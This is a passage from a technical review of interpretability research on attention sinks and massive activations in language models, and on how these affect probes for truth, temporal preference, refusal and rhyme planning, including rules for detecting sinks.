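A researcher could test this by training separate probes on bare statements and on the same statements after a short neutral sentence, which should move the massive activations away from the statement's closing full stop in LLaMA2-7B. In LLaMA2-13B, the closing full stop has no massive activations in either case, so the change in accuracy there would measure the effect of the extra context. If accuracy rose by 12 points in LLaMA2-7B and by 1 point in LLaMA2-13B, the 11-point difference would be evidence that massive activations at the full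 stop had reduced accuracy. Running the test on both raw and standardised states would also show how much of that loss came only from scale.

### Replacing a colon with a full stop

A truth direction might depend on the token at the reading position rather than on the statement. Poulis and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared bare statements, which ended in a full stop, with prompts that asked the model to judge the statements and ended in "Answer:".

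As a control, they replaced the colon with a full stop. They also removed "Answer:", which moved the reading position back to the statement's full stop. In another control, they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with meaningless words or a request to read the sentence.

| Prompt | Token the probe reads | Similarity to the direction from bare statements |
|---|---|---|
| Question, statement, "Answer:" | colon | low in early and middle layers |
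| Question, statement, "Answer." | full stop after "Answer" | almost the same as with the colon |
| Question, statement | full stop of the statement | high |
| Other opening, statement, "Answer:" | colon | low in most layers, but higher than with the question |

Probes reading at the colon and at the full stop after "Answer" had very similar directions, especially in the later layers, where truth directions emerge, so the choice of symbol has little effect in this template. Adding only the question also changes the direction little, but adding both the question and the "Answer" cue changes it a lot. For simple city statements, the directions from bare and instructed prompts are nearly orthogonal.

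A researcher who trains a probe on bare statements should therefore not expect it to keep working when the statement follows "Answer:", even if both prompts end in a full stop. Poulis and colleagues tested this with probes for simple city statements and their negations, which lost much of their accuracy in some layers. Instructions did improve transfer from one-step arithmetic to simple factual statements. At layer 25, a probe trained on the arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the factual statements without instructions and 1.0 with them.

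The control compares two ordinary tokens, so it does not test the effect of massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the same prompts would mix full stops that have massive activations with full stops that don't, because when a question comes before the statement, the massive activations would appear at the line break after the question instead of at the statement's full stop. Even the comparison between a bare statement and the same statement after a question, which gave very similar directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would then involve two very different states.

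### The case against reading only the last token

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) object in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that most truth probes rely on the assumption that the last token carries the whole signal. They argue that in "Boston is in the US.", a signal from earlier in the sentence might not survive until the full stop.

They divide each statement into a part that cannot yet be true or false and a part that settles which it is. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the first part runs up to "in" and the second is "Latvia". Under a causal mask, no token before "Latvia" can hold the truth value, so for such sentences the disagreement is over two neighbouring positions, the last word and the full stop. In other sentences, the deciding word can be further from the full stop, as "Latvia" is in "Riga is in Latvia, according to every map on the wall."

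Their alternative, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), selects informative tokens from the data. It treats a statement as a bag of hidden states, one for each token. A positive label means that at least one token in the bag carries the signal, and a negative label means that none does. Training has three stages:

1. A support vector machine, which is a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, learns from the labelled bags.
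2. The method scores all tokens in the positive bags and keeps a fraction *η* with the highest scores, provided that they belong to the part that settles the matter. With 1,000 positive statements of nine tokens each and *η* = 0.1, this gives 900 candidates. If 150 of them come too early in their sentences, 750 remain as positive examples and all other tokens become negative ones.
3. A second support vector machine learns from these individual tokens and ignores which statement they came from.

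Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one such probe for true statements, one for false statements and one for statements that are neither, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate.", which uses invented names. If $g_k$ is the score from probe *k*, they combine the three with softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k g_k + \beta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j g_j + \beta_j}}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are learned numbers. Conformal prediction then turns the scores into a set of possible labels that includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with several labels indicates uncertainty.

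Tests of the method covered 16 open models and used statements about cities, drugs and the meanings of words. Common probes did not provide a truth direction that was both reliable and transferable, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. The signals for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, and statements that were neither true nor false produced a third signal.

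These results are stronger evidence against two-class probes than against reading at the full stop. sAwMIL changes the reading position, the number of classes and the classifier at once, so an advantage over older probes could come from any of them. Training the same three-class probe at the last word and at the full stop would isolate the effect of position.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also show that probes trained on last tokens give confident truth labels to words such as "the", "city" and "of", where nothing is yet true or false. This is a good reason not to apply such probes to every token in a text. But the probes were not trained on these words, so their mistakes there do not show that the full stop lacks the signal.

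Moving the reading position to the last word can also leak lexical information to the probe, because that word differs between statements. Reading at the full stop reduces the leak but does not rule it out, since attention can copy the last word's identity to that position. A lookup table that predicts the label from the last word alone is therefore a useful baseline at either position.

Reading every token also brings back the problem of scale, because the bag includes any sinks, and support vector machines are sensitive to the size of their inputs. A researcher using this method on LLaMA2-7B would need to standardise the hidden states first.

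### Information that a sink passes to later tokens

A sink can influence what a probe reads at other tokens, because every token that attends to the sink receives part of its value vector. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, call this "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, the attention block adds a common vector to their states, and later layers use that vector to treat them as a group.

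The main example comes from Phi-3 Medium. In one head of layer 3, two sinks drew attention from different groups of later tokens. The head's outputs clustered by which sink each token attended to, and similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. This explains why a model might benefit from more than one sink, which is hard to explain if sinks only absorb unused attention. But the clusters show only that the grouping persists, not that the model uses it.

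Zhang and colleagues also build a two-layer attention model in which the marks have a clear use. The task is to average the numbers that follow a separator. For example, if the input is 9, 4, separator, 2, 6, 7, the correct answer is 5. Each number *x* starts as the vector (*x*, −1), and the separator starts as (0, −*s*), where *s* is large.

In the first layer, a number after the separator has an attention score of *s* with it, which exceeds all its other scores if *s* is large enough. The layer reverses the sign of the second coordinate and adds the result to the state. With *s* = 100, the states become approximately:

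| Token | Before the first layer | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | (9, −1) | (9, 0) |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 0) |
| Separator | (0, −100) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) |
| 6 | (6, −1) | (6, 99) |
| 7 | (7, −1) | (7, 99) |

The second layer gives equal attention to all tokens with a large second coordinate and almost none to the others. Its output is (2 + 6 + 7) / 3 = 5. The separator makes this possible, but its own state contains none of the numbers, so a probe there could not recover the average. A probe on a later token could use the mark to detect that the token follows the separator.

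The later version of the work appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *Attention Sinks*. According to its abstract, probing experiments found that punctuation marks carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. The abstract also distinguishes the first token, which is a sink in every prompt, from punctuation, which becomes a sink only in some.

There are two ways in which a mark could carry truth, and they have opposite implications for a probe at the sink. The mark that sink *s* leaves on a later token *i* in one head is

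$$m_i = A_{i,s}\, W_O W_V x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the sink's normalised state. If $x_s$ differs between true and false statements, the information is in the sink, and a probe there might find it. But if $x_s$ is constant and later tokens give the sink 90% of their attention after a true statement and 60% after a false one, the size of the mark reveals the truth while the sink's state reveals nothing. A BOS token can pass on information only in the second way, because its state never changes.

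Because of the causal mask, a full stop can mark only itself and the tokens after it. When a statement ends the input, a probe at its closing full stop can detect marks from earlier sinks, but there are no later tokens to receive the full stop's own mark. To study that mark, a researcher has to add text after the statement and probe the added tokens.

### Probing attention to sinks instead of their states

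A probe can also use the attention that sinks receive instead of hidden states. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to detect hallucinated answers. For every head in every layer, the method computes the average attention each token receives, sorts these averages and keeps the *k* highest. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, *k* = 10 would give a classifier 10,240 numbers. Sorting discards the order of the tokens, so the classifier's input does not show whether a high value belongs to a BOS token, a full stop or an ordinary word.

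*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports that the classifier relies most on sinks with large value vectors, even though it uses only attention. An and colleagues found that most sinks in LLaMA2-7B have unusually small value vectors. The useful sinks may therefore be the ones that pass substantial content to other tokens, rather than those that let a head do nothing.

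The method classifies answers generated by a model, unlike the truth probes above, which were applied to statements supplied by a researcher. Its success also depends on how strongly other tokens attend to the sinks, so it isn't evidence that a linear probe would find the same information in a full stop's hidden state.

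## The trailing newline of a chat prompt against the last word of content

Unlike a full stop at the end of a statement, the last token of a chat prompt usually isn't part of the text, because the chat format adds several tokens after the user's message. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports results from probes trained first on the last of these template tokens, a newline, and then on the last token of the content.

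### The correction and its size

The probes classified options as short-term or long-term from the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers, numbered here from 0 as in the paper. The dataset had 300 pairs of texts, or 600 texts in total. Both texts in a pair contained the same question, each with a different answer. For example, "Organizational focus should be on" was followed by "Firefighting and troubleshooting" in one text and "Culture-building and capability development" in the other.

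The chat format puts five template tokens after each answer: a marker that ends the user's turn, a newline, a marker that opens a new turn, the word "assistant" and another newline. The researchers first read the final newline, then switched to the token just before the end-of-turn marker.

| | Final newline | Last token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | about 93% | 99.2% |
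| Norm of the difference vector | 2.62 | 30.30 |

The difference vector is the average hidden state for long-term answers minus the average for short-term ones, as in a mass-mean probe.

The researchers trained a probe on standardised states at every layer, using 80% of the pairs and keeping both texts of a pair on the same side of the split. Every question occurs once with each label, so the probe cannot infer the class from the question alone. At the last token of the answer, accuracy rose from about 80% at layer 0 to more than 95% around layer 17 and peaked at layer 26.

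The remaining 20% is only 60 pairs, or 120 texts. An accuracy of 99.2% means 119 correct answers, and 93% means about 112, so the improvement comes from about seven texts in one random split. Choosing the best of 36 layers by test accuracy also inflates both results. The improvement is probably real, though. If the two probes were equally good and disagreed on seven texts, the same probe would be right on all seven only about 1.6% of the time.

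### A template token need not be a sink

The paper does not establish that the final newline is a sink or has massive activations, and some signs suggest otherwise, so this may not be another case of a sink spoiling a probe.

In Qwen3-4B, a close relative of this model, the main sink is the first token. In a chat prompt, that is the marker that opens the first turn, far from the final newline. The small difference vector also counts against massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation has a standard deviation of 141. With 300 texts in each class, chance alone would typically make the class averages differ in that dimension by

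$$141 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{300}} \approx 11.5$$

The whole difference vector at the newline had a norm of 2.62. This is only indirect evidence, because massive activations in Qwen may vary less.

The trailing newline can also give a weak signal because it is a template token. Like the full stop at the end of a statement, it is the same token in every text, so its activation can differ between texts only through attention to earlier tokens. The last word of the answer has information of its own and can gather more from the words before it.

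| Token | Template token? | Sink? | What a probe can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a Qwen3 chat prompt | yes | probably | nothing about the text, because it comes first |
| Newline after "assistant" | yes | not established | what attention has brought from the prompt |
| First full stop in LLaMA2-7B | no | yes | what attention has brought from the sentence, at a scale that can disrupt training |
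| Last word of an answer | no | usually not | the word itself and what attention has added |

Standardisation can help when the content at a sink is hard for a probe to learn, but it cannot add information to a template token that has received little, so the two problems need different remedies.

The final newline may also have received little of the information because the model did not need it there. At that point the model has to predict the first word of its reply. The texts contained a question and an answer but no request to judge how far ahead the answer looked, so the model could begin a reply without working that out. Even so, the probe reached 93%, so the newline held most of what was needed to classify these texts.

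### Does the last word give the answer away?

The last token of the answer differs between texts, so the higher accuracy there could come partly from which word it is. A probe might learn that "troubleshooting" is typical of short-term answers and "development" of long-term ones.

The researchers excluded words such as "years" from the 300 pairs and reserved explicit expressions of time for a second dataset, with answers such as "Products we can ship this quarter" and "Technologies that matter in 20 years". But the 80% accuracy at layer 0 suggests that other words also reveal the class, since the model has had almost no opportunity to combine words into a judgement by then.

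Neither of the paper's two controls rules out the possibility that the probes relied on the last word. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50% at every layer, which shows that the real probes did not succeed by overfitting. But shuffling also breaks the connection between words and labels, so a probe that relied entirely on the last word would fall to about 50% too.

Transfer to the second dataset is better evidence. At layer 26, probes trained on the pairs without time words classified more than 95% of the explicit answers correctly. However, accuracy on the two datasets was similar at every layer, including the earliest ones. A lexical leak can transfer to new vocabulary because words with related meanings have similar embeddings. For example, a probe that has learned to associate "development" with long-term answers might also respond correctly to "years".

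A table of last words, like the table of first words described earlier, would be too weak a baseline because many last words probably occur only once or twice in 600 texts. A probe trained on the embedding of the last token would be better, since it can generalise to words that are not in its training data.

To test whether the last word's six-point advantage over the newline comes from the word's identity, the researchers could rewrite the answers so that both members of each pair end in the same word, such as "Repair the existing system" and "Design a better system". They could then compare the two reading positions again. If the advantage remained, the word's identity could not explain it. If it disappeared, the original improvement probably came from the final words.

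### What the difference vector shows

The norm of the difference vector depends on the scale of the hidden states as well as on how well they separate the classes. Its growth by a factor of 11.6 looks much larger than the change in accuracy, but does not by itself show that the classes are better separated. If every activation at one token were ten times as large, the difference vector would be too, but a probe on standardised states would perform exactly as before.

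A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose that a probe's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s* in each class, and that the class averages are a distance *D* apart. The probe's accuracy is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{D}{2s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 93% requires *D* to be about 3.0 standard deviations, and 99.2% requires about 4.8. By this measure the classes moved only 1.6 times further apart. Most of the growth in the norm would then reflect larger differences between hidden states in general, as one would expect at a token that is a different word in each text.

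*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* describes the earlier vector as "essentially normalized noise". The newline itself clearly held more than noise, or the probe could not have reached 93%. The vector could still have been mostly noise, because small accidental differences add up over 2,560 dimensions. If each dimension had a standard deviation of 0.6, they would produce a norm of about

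$$0.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2{,}560}{300}} \approx 2.5$$

even if the two classes did not differ at all. The actual standard deviation at the newline is unknown. To find out how noisy the vector was, a researcher could compute it separately from two halves of the pairs. Two vectors that reflect a real difference should point in similar directions, whereas two noisy ones would be nearly orthogonal.

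The researchers wanted the vector for steering, which changes what the model writes by adding a multiple of the vector to its hidden states. They first scaled the vector to length one, so its original norm did not affect the steering strength. Only a better direction could have improved the steering, and the comparison of the two positions does not include a steering test with the earlier vector.

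### The model's own choice at the turn change

The same template tokens appear much more informative when the model has to make a choice. In another experiment, the researchers gave 4,588 prompts to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Each prompt offered two investments, such as $20,000 in 6 months or $500,000 in 10 years, and many set a time horizon of between one second and five centuries.

The researchers plotted the hidden states at layer 31 for the first four template tokens after the message, along the two directions in which the states vary most. They coloured each point by the option the model later chose. At the end-of-turn marker, the points for short-term and long-term choices overlap heavily. They separate gradually over the next tokens and form two distinct groups at "assistant". The researchers conclude that, over these tokens, attention turns information about the time horizon into a choice.

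The plots alone don't establish this, because a probe can easily read a property that isn't visible in the first two principal components. For example, the two classes in the paper's own pairs without time words overlap completely in such a plot, yet a probe separates them almost perfectly. The choice might therefore already be readable at the end-of-turn marker. Training a probe at each of the four tokens would show whether it is.

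In another plot, the choices are already separable at layer 0 at the final newline, after "assistant", which makes it doubtful that the separate groups represent a decision. The first layer can bring information about individual words to the newline, but it could hardly compare two investments. The groups at that layer more likely reflect prompt features that correlate with the choice, such as the stated time horizon. To test this, a researcher could compare prompts with the same horizon that led to different choices.

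Patching provides some causal evidence. The researchers traced one pair of prompts in detail, only one of which contained an eight-month time horizon. Replacing hidden states had an effect at the words that stated the horizon and over about ten tokens around the beginning of the response. This fits the idea that the model retrieves the horizon shortly before it answers, but the evidence comes from a single pair, and the effect is not confined to the turn-change tokens.

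Template tokens can also carry information about mistakes in earlier reasoning. The researchers built 1,250 chains of arithmetic steps, inserted errors into some, and trained probes to detect whether a chain contained an error so far. Accuracy was 50% at layer 0 and peaked at 95.3% at layer 25. From layer 19 on, it was above 93% at both the end-of-turn marker and "assistant". Step number could explain some of this accuracy, since later steps are more likely to follow an error. But if the error-free chains and the two kinds of faulty chain were equally common, guessing from step number would reach only about 67%.

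### Refusal at template tokens

A template token might be the better reading position for a probe that targets refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models encode harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the template tokens that follow it. Removing those template tokens made all the tested models refuse fewer harmful instructions.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that features linked to refusal are most active at the template tokens near the end of the prompt. But it interprets the removal experiment more cautiously. Chat models are rarely trained on prompts without these tokens, so removing them may reduce refusal because the format is unfamiliar, not necessarily because the refusal features are missing.

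If this division holds more widely, researchers who want to know what a model has understood about a message should start with the message's last token, and those who want to predict the reply should also try the template tokens. The probe for short-term and long-term answers looks for what the model has understood, which would explain why moving it back to the content helped.

### Planning a rhyme at a line break

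The newlines so far came from the chat format, but a newline in ordinary text can also hold information about what the model will write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ends the second line with "rabbit".

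The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the model's feed-forward blocks with features that people can interpret. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature instead, the line ended in "green", although this no longer rhymed.

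The intervention changed the output, which makes it stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy. It does not show whether the newline was a sink, and outsiders cannot check because Claude's weights are not public. In LLaMA2-7B, the first newline would have massive activations if no full stop came before it.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposed much simpler methods for detecting such planning and applied them to a range of models. Across these models, steering could change the rhyme a model produced and, in a separate task, its answer to a question.

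Other results suggest that successful steering at a newline is not enough to show that a model stores its plan there. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested small open models and found that the newline was sensitive to any added direction, whether or not it related to rhyme. The size of the effect depended on the transcoder and varied by six orders of magnitude. Activation patching, which needs no transcoder or choice of steering strength, showed no sign of a plan at the newline. The models may be too small, since none was near the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

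A model can also write a rhyme without planning it at the line break. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes models that begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, they attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

*Where's the Plan?* compares probing and patching at the same position. In three families of models, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But patching the line break had almost no effect in any model except Gemma-3-27B, because the other models still relied on the rhyme word in the first line. Gemma-3-27B switched to relying on the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer from the rhyme word to the line break.

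A token can therefore be a valid reading position even if it is a newline. Gemma-3-27B takes its rhyme from the newline token, so a researcher who excluded newlines would miss it. In the other models, a probe would also succeed at this position, but the information it reads there has almost no effect on what they write.

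## Sink tokens that appear late in long texts

A researcher who reads one token per text can avoid the known sinks. But some probes read every token of a long output, for example to find the step where a calculation goes wrong. Leaving out the first token does not always remove every sink from what these probes read, because in some models ordinary-looking tokens become sinks hundreds or thousands of tokens into the text.

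### Secondary sinks in reasoning traces

In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for sinks in reasoning traces, the long workings that some models write before they answer. They gave competition mathematics problems to DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Qwen3-32B and found the tokens that received unusually high attention. These tokens had norms at least ten times the average for other tokens and pointed in nearly the same direction as the BOS token.

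DeepSeek-14B is a version of Qwen2.5-14B that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning. In one of its traces, the BOS token and two template tokens became sinks in an early layer. Tokens 1120, 2768 and 9530 had ordinary hidden states, keys and values until layer 22 (counting from 0), and from then on their norms closely followed those of the BOS token. Wong and colleagues call such tokens secondary sinks. They form in later layers than the BOS sink and last for 2 to 22 layers, or at most about half the network.

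Secondary sinks are mostly newlines, digits and punctuation. In Qwen3-14B, newlines make up 20% of them, and the digits 0, 1, 2 and 9 together make up 32%. The paper describes these tokens as semantically uninformative. But a digit in a calculation can be part of the result, and a probe for arithmetic errors might well read the activations at that position.

To compare models, the researchers fed 30 of DeepSeek-14B's traces to models from 11 families and counted the tokens whose hidden states had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS token's.

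| Model | Layer where most begin | Secondary sinks | Average per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 22 | 75 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22 | 87 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 16 | 80 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9 | 7,662 | 255 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 and 9 | 33,727 | 1,124 |
| Qwen2-7B | 17 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 12 | 68,709 | 2,290 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CodeLlama-7B, Mathstral-7B | – | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the sinks at the start of the text would therefore have been enough in Llama-3.1-8B but not in most of the larger Qwen models. Phi-4 also had secondary sinks, but exactly as many as there were traces, so they may be a fixed token near the start.

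Checking a few test outputs may not reveal the problem. DeepSeek-14B had only 214 secondary sinks in a second set of 500 traces, so at least 286 traces contained none.

Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks support reasoning, because they become more common after training on mathematics and stronger after training on reasoning. The counts for Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-Math-7B fit the claim about mathematics. But DeepSeek-14B has slightly fewer secondary sinks than the Qwen2.5 model it comes from, and DeepSeek-32B has 52 compared with 72 in its Qwen2.5 model. Training on reasoning therefore does not always make secondary sinks more common.

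### How an ordinary token becomes a secondary sink

In DeepSeek-14B, the feed-forward block of layer 22 turns these late tokens into sinks. Wong and colleagues followed 75 future sinks through this block. Their states had little similarity to the BOS token's when they entered the block, but the block's output pointed almost exactly in the BOS direction. Tokens with a larger output received more attention afterward and remained sinks for more layers.

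The earlier layers largely determine which tokens will become sinks. By layer 19, future sinks already form a separate cluster from other uninformative tokens. Replacing a future sink's state in an earlier layer with the average state of ordinary tokens often prevented the sink from appearing, and later replacements were more effective. A probe might therefore detect a future sink while the token's norm is still typical.

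Isolation in the early layers may explain why a first full stop becomes a sink, but it probably does not explain secondary sinks. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) isolated the 16th token of a text by forcing it to attend only to itself. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 1% to 84%. Across five models, isolating the token only in the first three layers produced 90–93% of the full effect, while isolating it only in three middle or late layers produced almost none. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether sinks that arise naturally in the middle of a text have the same cause.

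### End-of-text and BOS tokens inside a text

Pipelines that join several documents into one input often separate them with an end-of-text token. To test this token's effect, Kim and colleagues replaced a single token of a text with it and recorded how often it became the strongest sink in matched models with and without gated attention.

| Position of end-of-text token | Strongest sink, ungated | Strongest sink, gated | Average attention, ungated | Average attention, gated |
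|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 93.0% | 70.6% | 0.200 | 0.037 |
| One quarter through | 87.8% | 75.3% | 0.181 | 0.041 |
| Halfway | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0.199 | 0.055 |
| Three quarters through | 95.3% | 99.0% | 0.237 | 0.086 |

When the end-of-text token came later in the text, the first token was no longer the main sink. Leaving out only the first position would then remove a minor sink and keep the strongest one. Gating weakened the sink but hardly moved it. The experiment measured attention rather than the size of the hidden states, so it does not show that activations at the end-of-text token are massive.

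Longer texts can also shift attention away from the first token without any special token. Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia-410M model on contexts of about 8,000 tokens. When the test texts grew from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the first token's share of attention fell from 0.015 to 0.008, while the average share of the strongest sinks stayed at 0.058.

A BOS token can have a similar effect in the middle of a text. Kiya and colleagues swapped it with the 16th token and found a sink at its new position in 76% of heads in LLaMA2-7B, 43% in Llama 3.2 3B and 64% in Mistral 7B v0.3. In LLaMA2-7B the moved token also had massive activations. *House of Cards* found none at a BOS token in the middle of its sentence about summer and winter, possibly because a full stop came before it. In the texts Kiya and colleagues used, only 15 tokens came before the BOS token, and in many cases they probably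 didn't include a full stop.

### Repeated words

A long run of one word can also produce sinks. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) show that this happens because the model gradually stops distinguishing the repeated word from a first token.

Suppose that *k* other tokens come first, followed by *n* copies of one word. In the first layer, all copies have the same value vector *v*. If the last copy gives the earlier tokens a share *ε* of its attention, a head's output before the final projection is

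$$(1-\varepsilon)\,v + \varepsilon\,\bar v_{\text{prefix}}, \qquad \varepsilon \le \frac{k\,e^{B}}{n\,e^{-B}} = \frac{k}{n}\,e^{2B}$$

Here $\bar v_{\text{prefix}}$ is the weighted average of the earlier tokens' values, and all attention scores lie between −*B* and *B*. As *n* grows, *ε* approaches zero and the output approaches *v*, the head's output if the word stood alone. With equal scores, ten earlier tokens and 1,000 copies, *ε* is about 1%. Yona and colleagues prove that the final state, after all layers, converges in the same way. The late copies therefore become sinks too, since almost any token becomes a sink when it comes first.

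They report how many repetitions it took to produce a sink in four models:

| Model | Repetitions |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1,000 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 |

Switching off a few feed-forward neurons lowered the norms of both the BOS token and the repeated words, which is good evidence that they share a mechanism. But some repeated words, including "Another", "bit" and "dust", did not produce sinks in LLaMA2-7B. Ordinary prose never repeats a word this often, but text generated by a model stuck in a loop might.

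At the start of a text without a BOS token, even two copies of a token can be enough to produce massive activations. Each copy then has only identical tokens to attend to, so the first layer's output is exactly *v*. Kiya and colleagues found massive activations at every position when they fed Llama 3.2 3B a sequence of one repeated token. When a different token came third, the two copies before it had massive activations and later tokens did not. If a text begins with two identical dashes, excluding only the first position may still leave in a token with massive activations. The effect was weaker in Mistral 7B and Pythia-1B and depended more on the words.

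### Hybrid linear-attention models

Linear attention summarises all earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. This saves computation on long texts but makes details harder to retrieve, so hybrid models also use full attention in some layers (one in four in Qwen3.5, for example).

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in hybrid linear attention models peak just before each full-attention layer. In one 24-layer model, layer 11 writes an extreme value at the sink token. The heads of layer 12, which has full attention, attend strongly to that token, and the same layer cancels most of the value. Across ten models in which one layer in twelve has full attention, the sink's largest activation within a block of linear layers came right before full attention in 99.4–100% of cases, compared with 9.1% expected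 by chance.

The values persist longer when full attention is more frequent. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the values in the layers between two peaks stayed at an average of 18% of the lower peak's height when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. Peaks and plateaus also appeared in 12 public models with up to 397 billion parameters, including Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5, even though Qwen3.5 gates its full attention.

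The token with the largest activation also changes more often from one layer to the next than in a model with full attention throughout. If a researcher picks the largest-valued token separately at each layer, the results may describe several different tokens. Su and colleagues instead choose one token by the attention it receives and follow it through all layers:

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t<T}\; \frac{1}{L_F\,H\,(T-t)} \sum_{\ell}\sum_{m}\sum_{i=t+1}^{T} A_{i,t}^{\ell,m}$$

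The sums run over the $L_F$ full-attention layers, the *H* heads in each layer, and all later tokens, so they exclude a token's attention to itself.

### Three detection rules

**Norm.** The simplest rule flags token *t* if its norm is much larger than the median norm in the text:

$$\lVert h_t \rVert > c \cdot \mathrm{median}_s \lVert h_s \rVert$$

A factor of *c* = 10 would fit the sinks that Wong and colleagues found. The median is a safer reference than the mean because sinks raise the mean. In the earlier example with 1% sinks, the mean norm is 54 and the median is 32.

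Sun and colleagues (2024) look at single activations rather than norms. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) applies this criterion to an 18-layer model that controls robots. The BOS token met it in 17 layers, with a value 1,049 to 3,784 times the median, but received more attention than both the image tokens and the words in only 12 layers. A token with massive activations therefore does not always dominate attention.

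**Attention.** This rule flags token *t* if its average attention $\alpha_t$, as defined by Gu and colleagues, exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. What that threshold means depends on the length of the text. If every token in a text of *T* tokens spread its attention evenly, token *t* would have an average of

$$\frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\frac{1}{i}$$

If each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the average attention to the first token is 0.21 in a text of 16 tokens but only 0.001 in one of 10,000. With a threshold of 0.2, Kiya and colleagues counted 96% of LLaMA2-7B's heads as sink heads on sequences of 16 identical tokens, but none on sequences of 32.

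Other versions of the attention rule tend to miss late tokens because few tokens can attend to them. For example, if token 9530 is a sink in a text of 10,000 tokens, only 471 tokens, including itself, can attend to it.

- In most of their analyses, Kim and colleagues divide by the length of the whole text. By that measure the token's score could never exceed 0.047.
- For the end-of-text experiment, they divide by the number of tokens that can attend to the candidate, but require at least one eighth of the text to follow it. This excludes the last 1,250 tokens.
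- The survey by Su and colleagues gives 1,000 times the average total as a possible threshold. The token's total could be at most 471 times the average.

Dropping these restrictions creates the opposite problem at the end of a text. The last token receives attention only from itself, so it would count as a sink whenever it gave itself more than 30% of its attention.

**Direction.** Wong and colleagues compare each hidden state with that of the BOS token at the same layer:

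$$\cos(h_t, h_1) = \frac{h_t \cdot h_1}{\lVert h_t \rVert\,\lVert h_1 \rVert} > 0.95$$

Like the norm rule, this comparison needs only the hidden states. That is useful for long texts, because a single head has about 50 million attention weights in a text of 10,000 tokens. But the comparison is meaningful only at layers where the first token has massive activations, which in Qwen3-4B excludes the layers before the jump at layer 7. In Mistral without a BOS token, the first token may not be a suitable reference at any layer.

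### An example in which the rules disagree

The numbers in this example are invented. In a text of 10,000 tokens, an ordinary hidden state has a norm of 32. The BOS token has massive activations of 2,000 and 1,000 in two dimensions. In the same two dimensions, a digit at position 2,768 has values of 400 and 200, and a newline at position 6,000 has values of 100 and 50. A word at position 4,000 has a value of 450 in a different dimension. A separator at position 500 attracts a lot of attention, but its hidden state is ordinary. Apart from these large values, the states are unrelated.

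| Token | Norm divided by median | Average attention | Cosine with BOS | Rules that flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 70 | 0.50 | 1 | all three |
| Digit | 14 | 0.05 | 0.997 | norm, direction |
| Newline | 3.6 | 0.01 | 0.96 | direction |
| Word | 14 | 0.0002 | 0 | norm |
| Separator | 1 | 0.32 | 0 | attention |

The attention rule misses the digit, even though the digit receives about 280 times an even share of attention. The norm rule misses the newline because the newline's massive activations are too weak, and the direction rule misses the word because the word's large value is in a different dimension from the BOS token's. Only the attention rule flags the separator, which would not cause a scaling problem for a probe. That rule also cannot show whether later tokens attend to the separator because it is a sink or because they need its content.

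The direction rule is more sensitive than its strict-looking threshold suggests. If a token's norm is *r* times the ordinary norm and all the extra length lies in the BOS direction, its cosine with the BOS token is about

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{r^2}}$$

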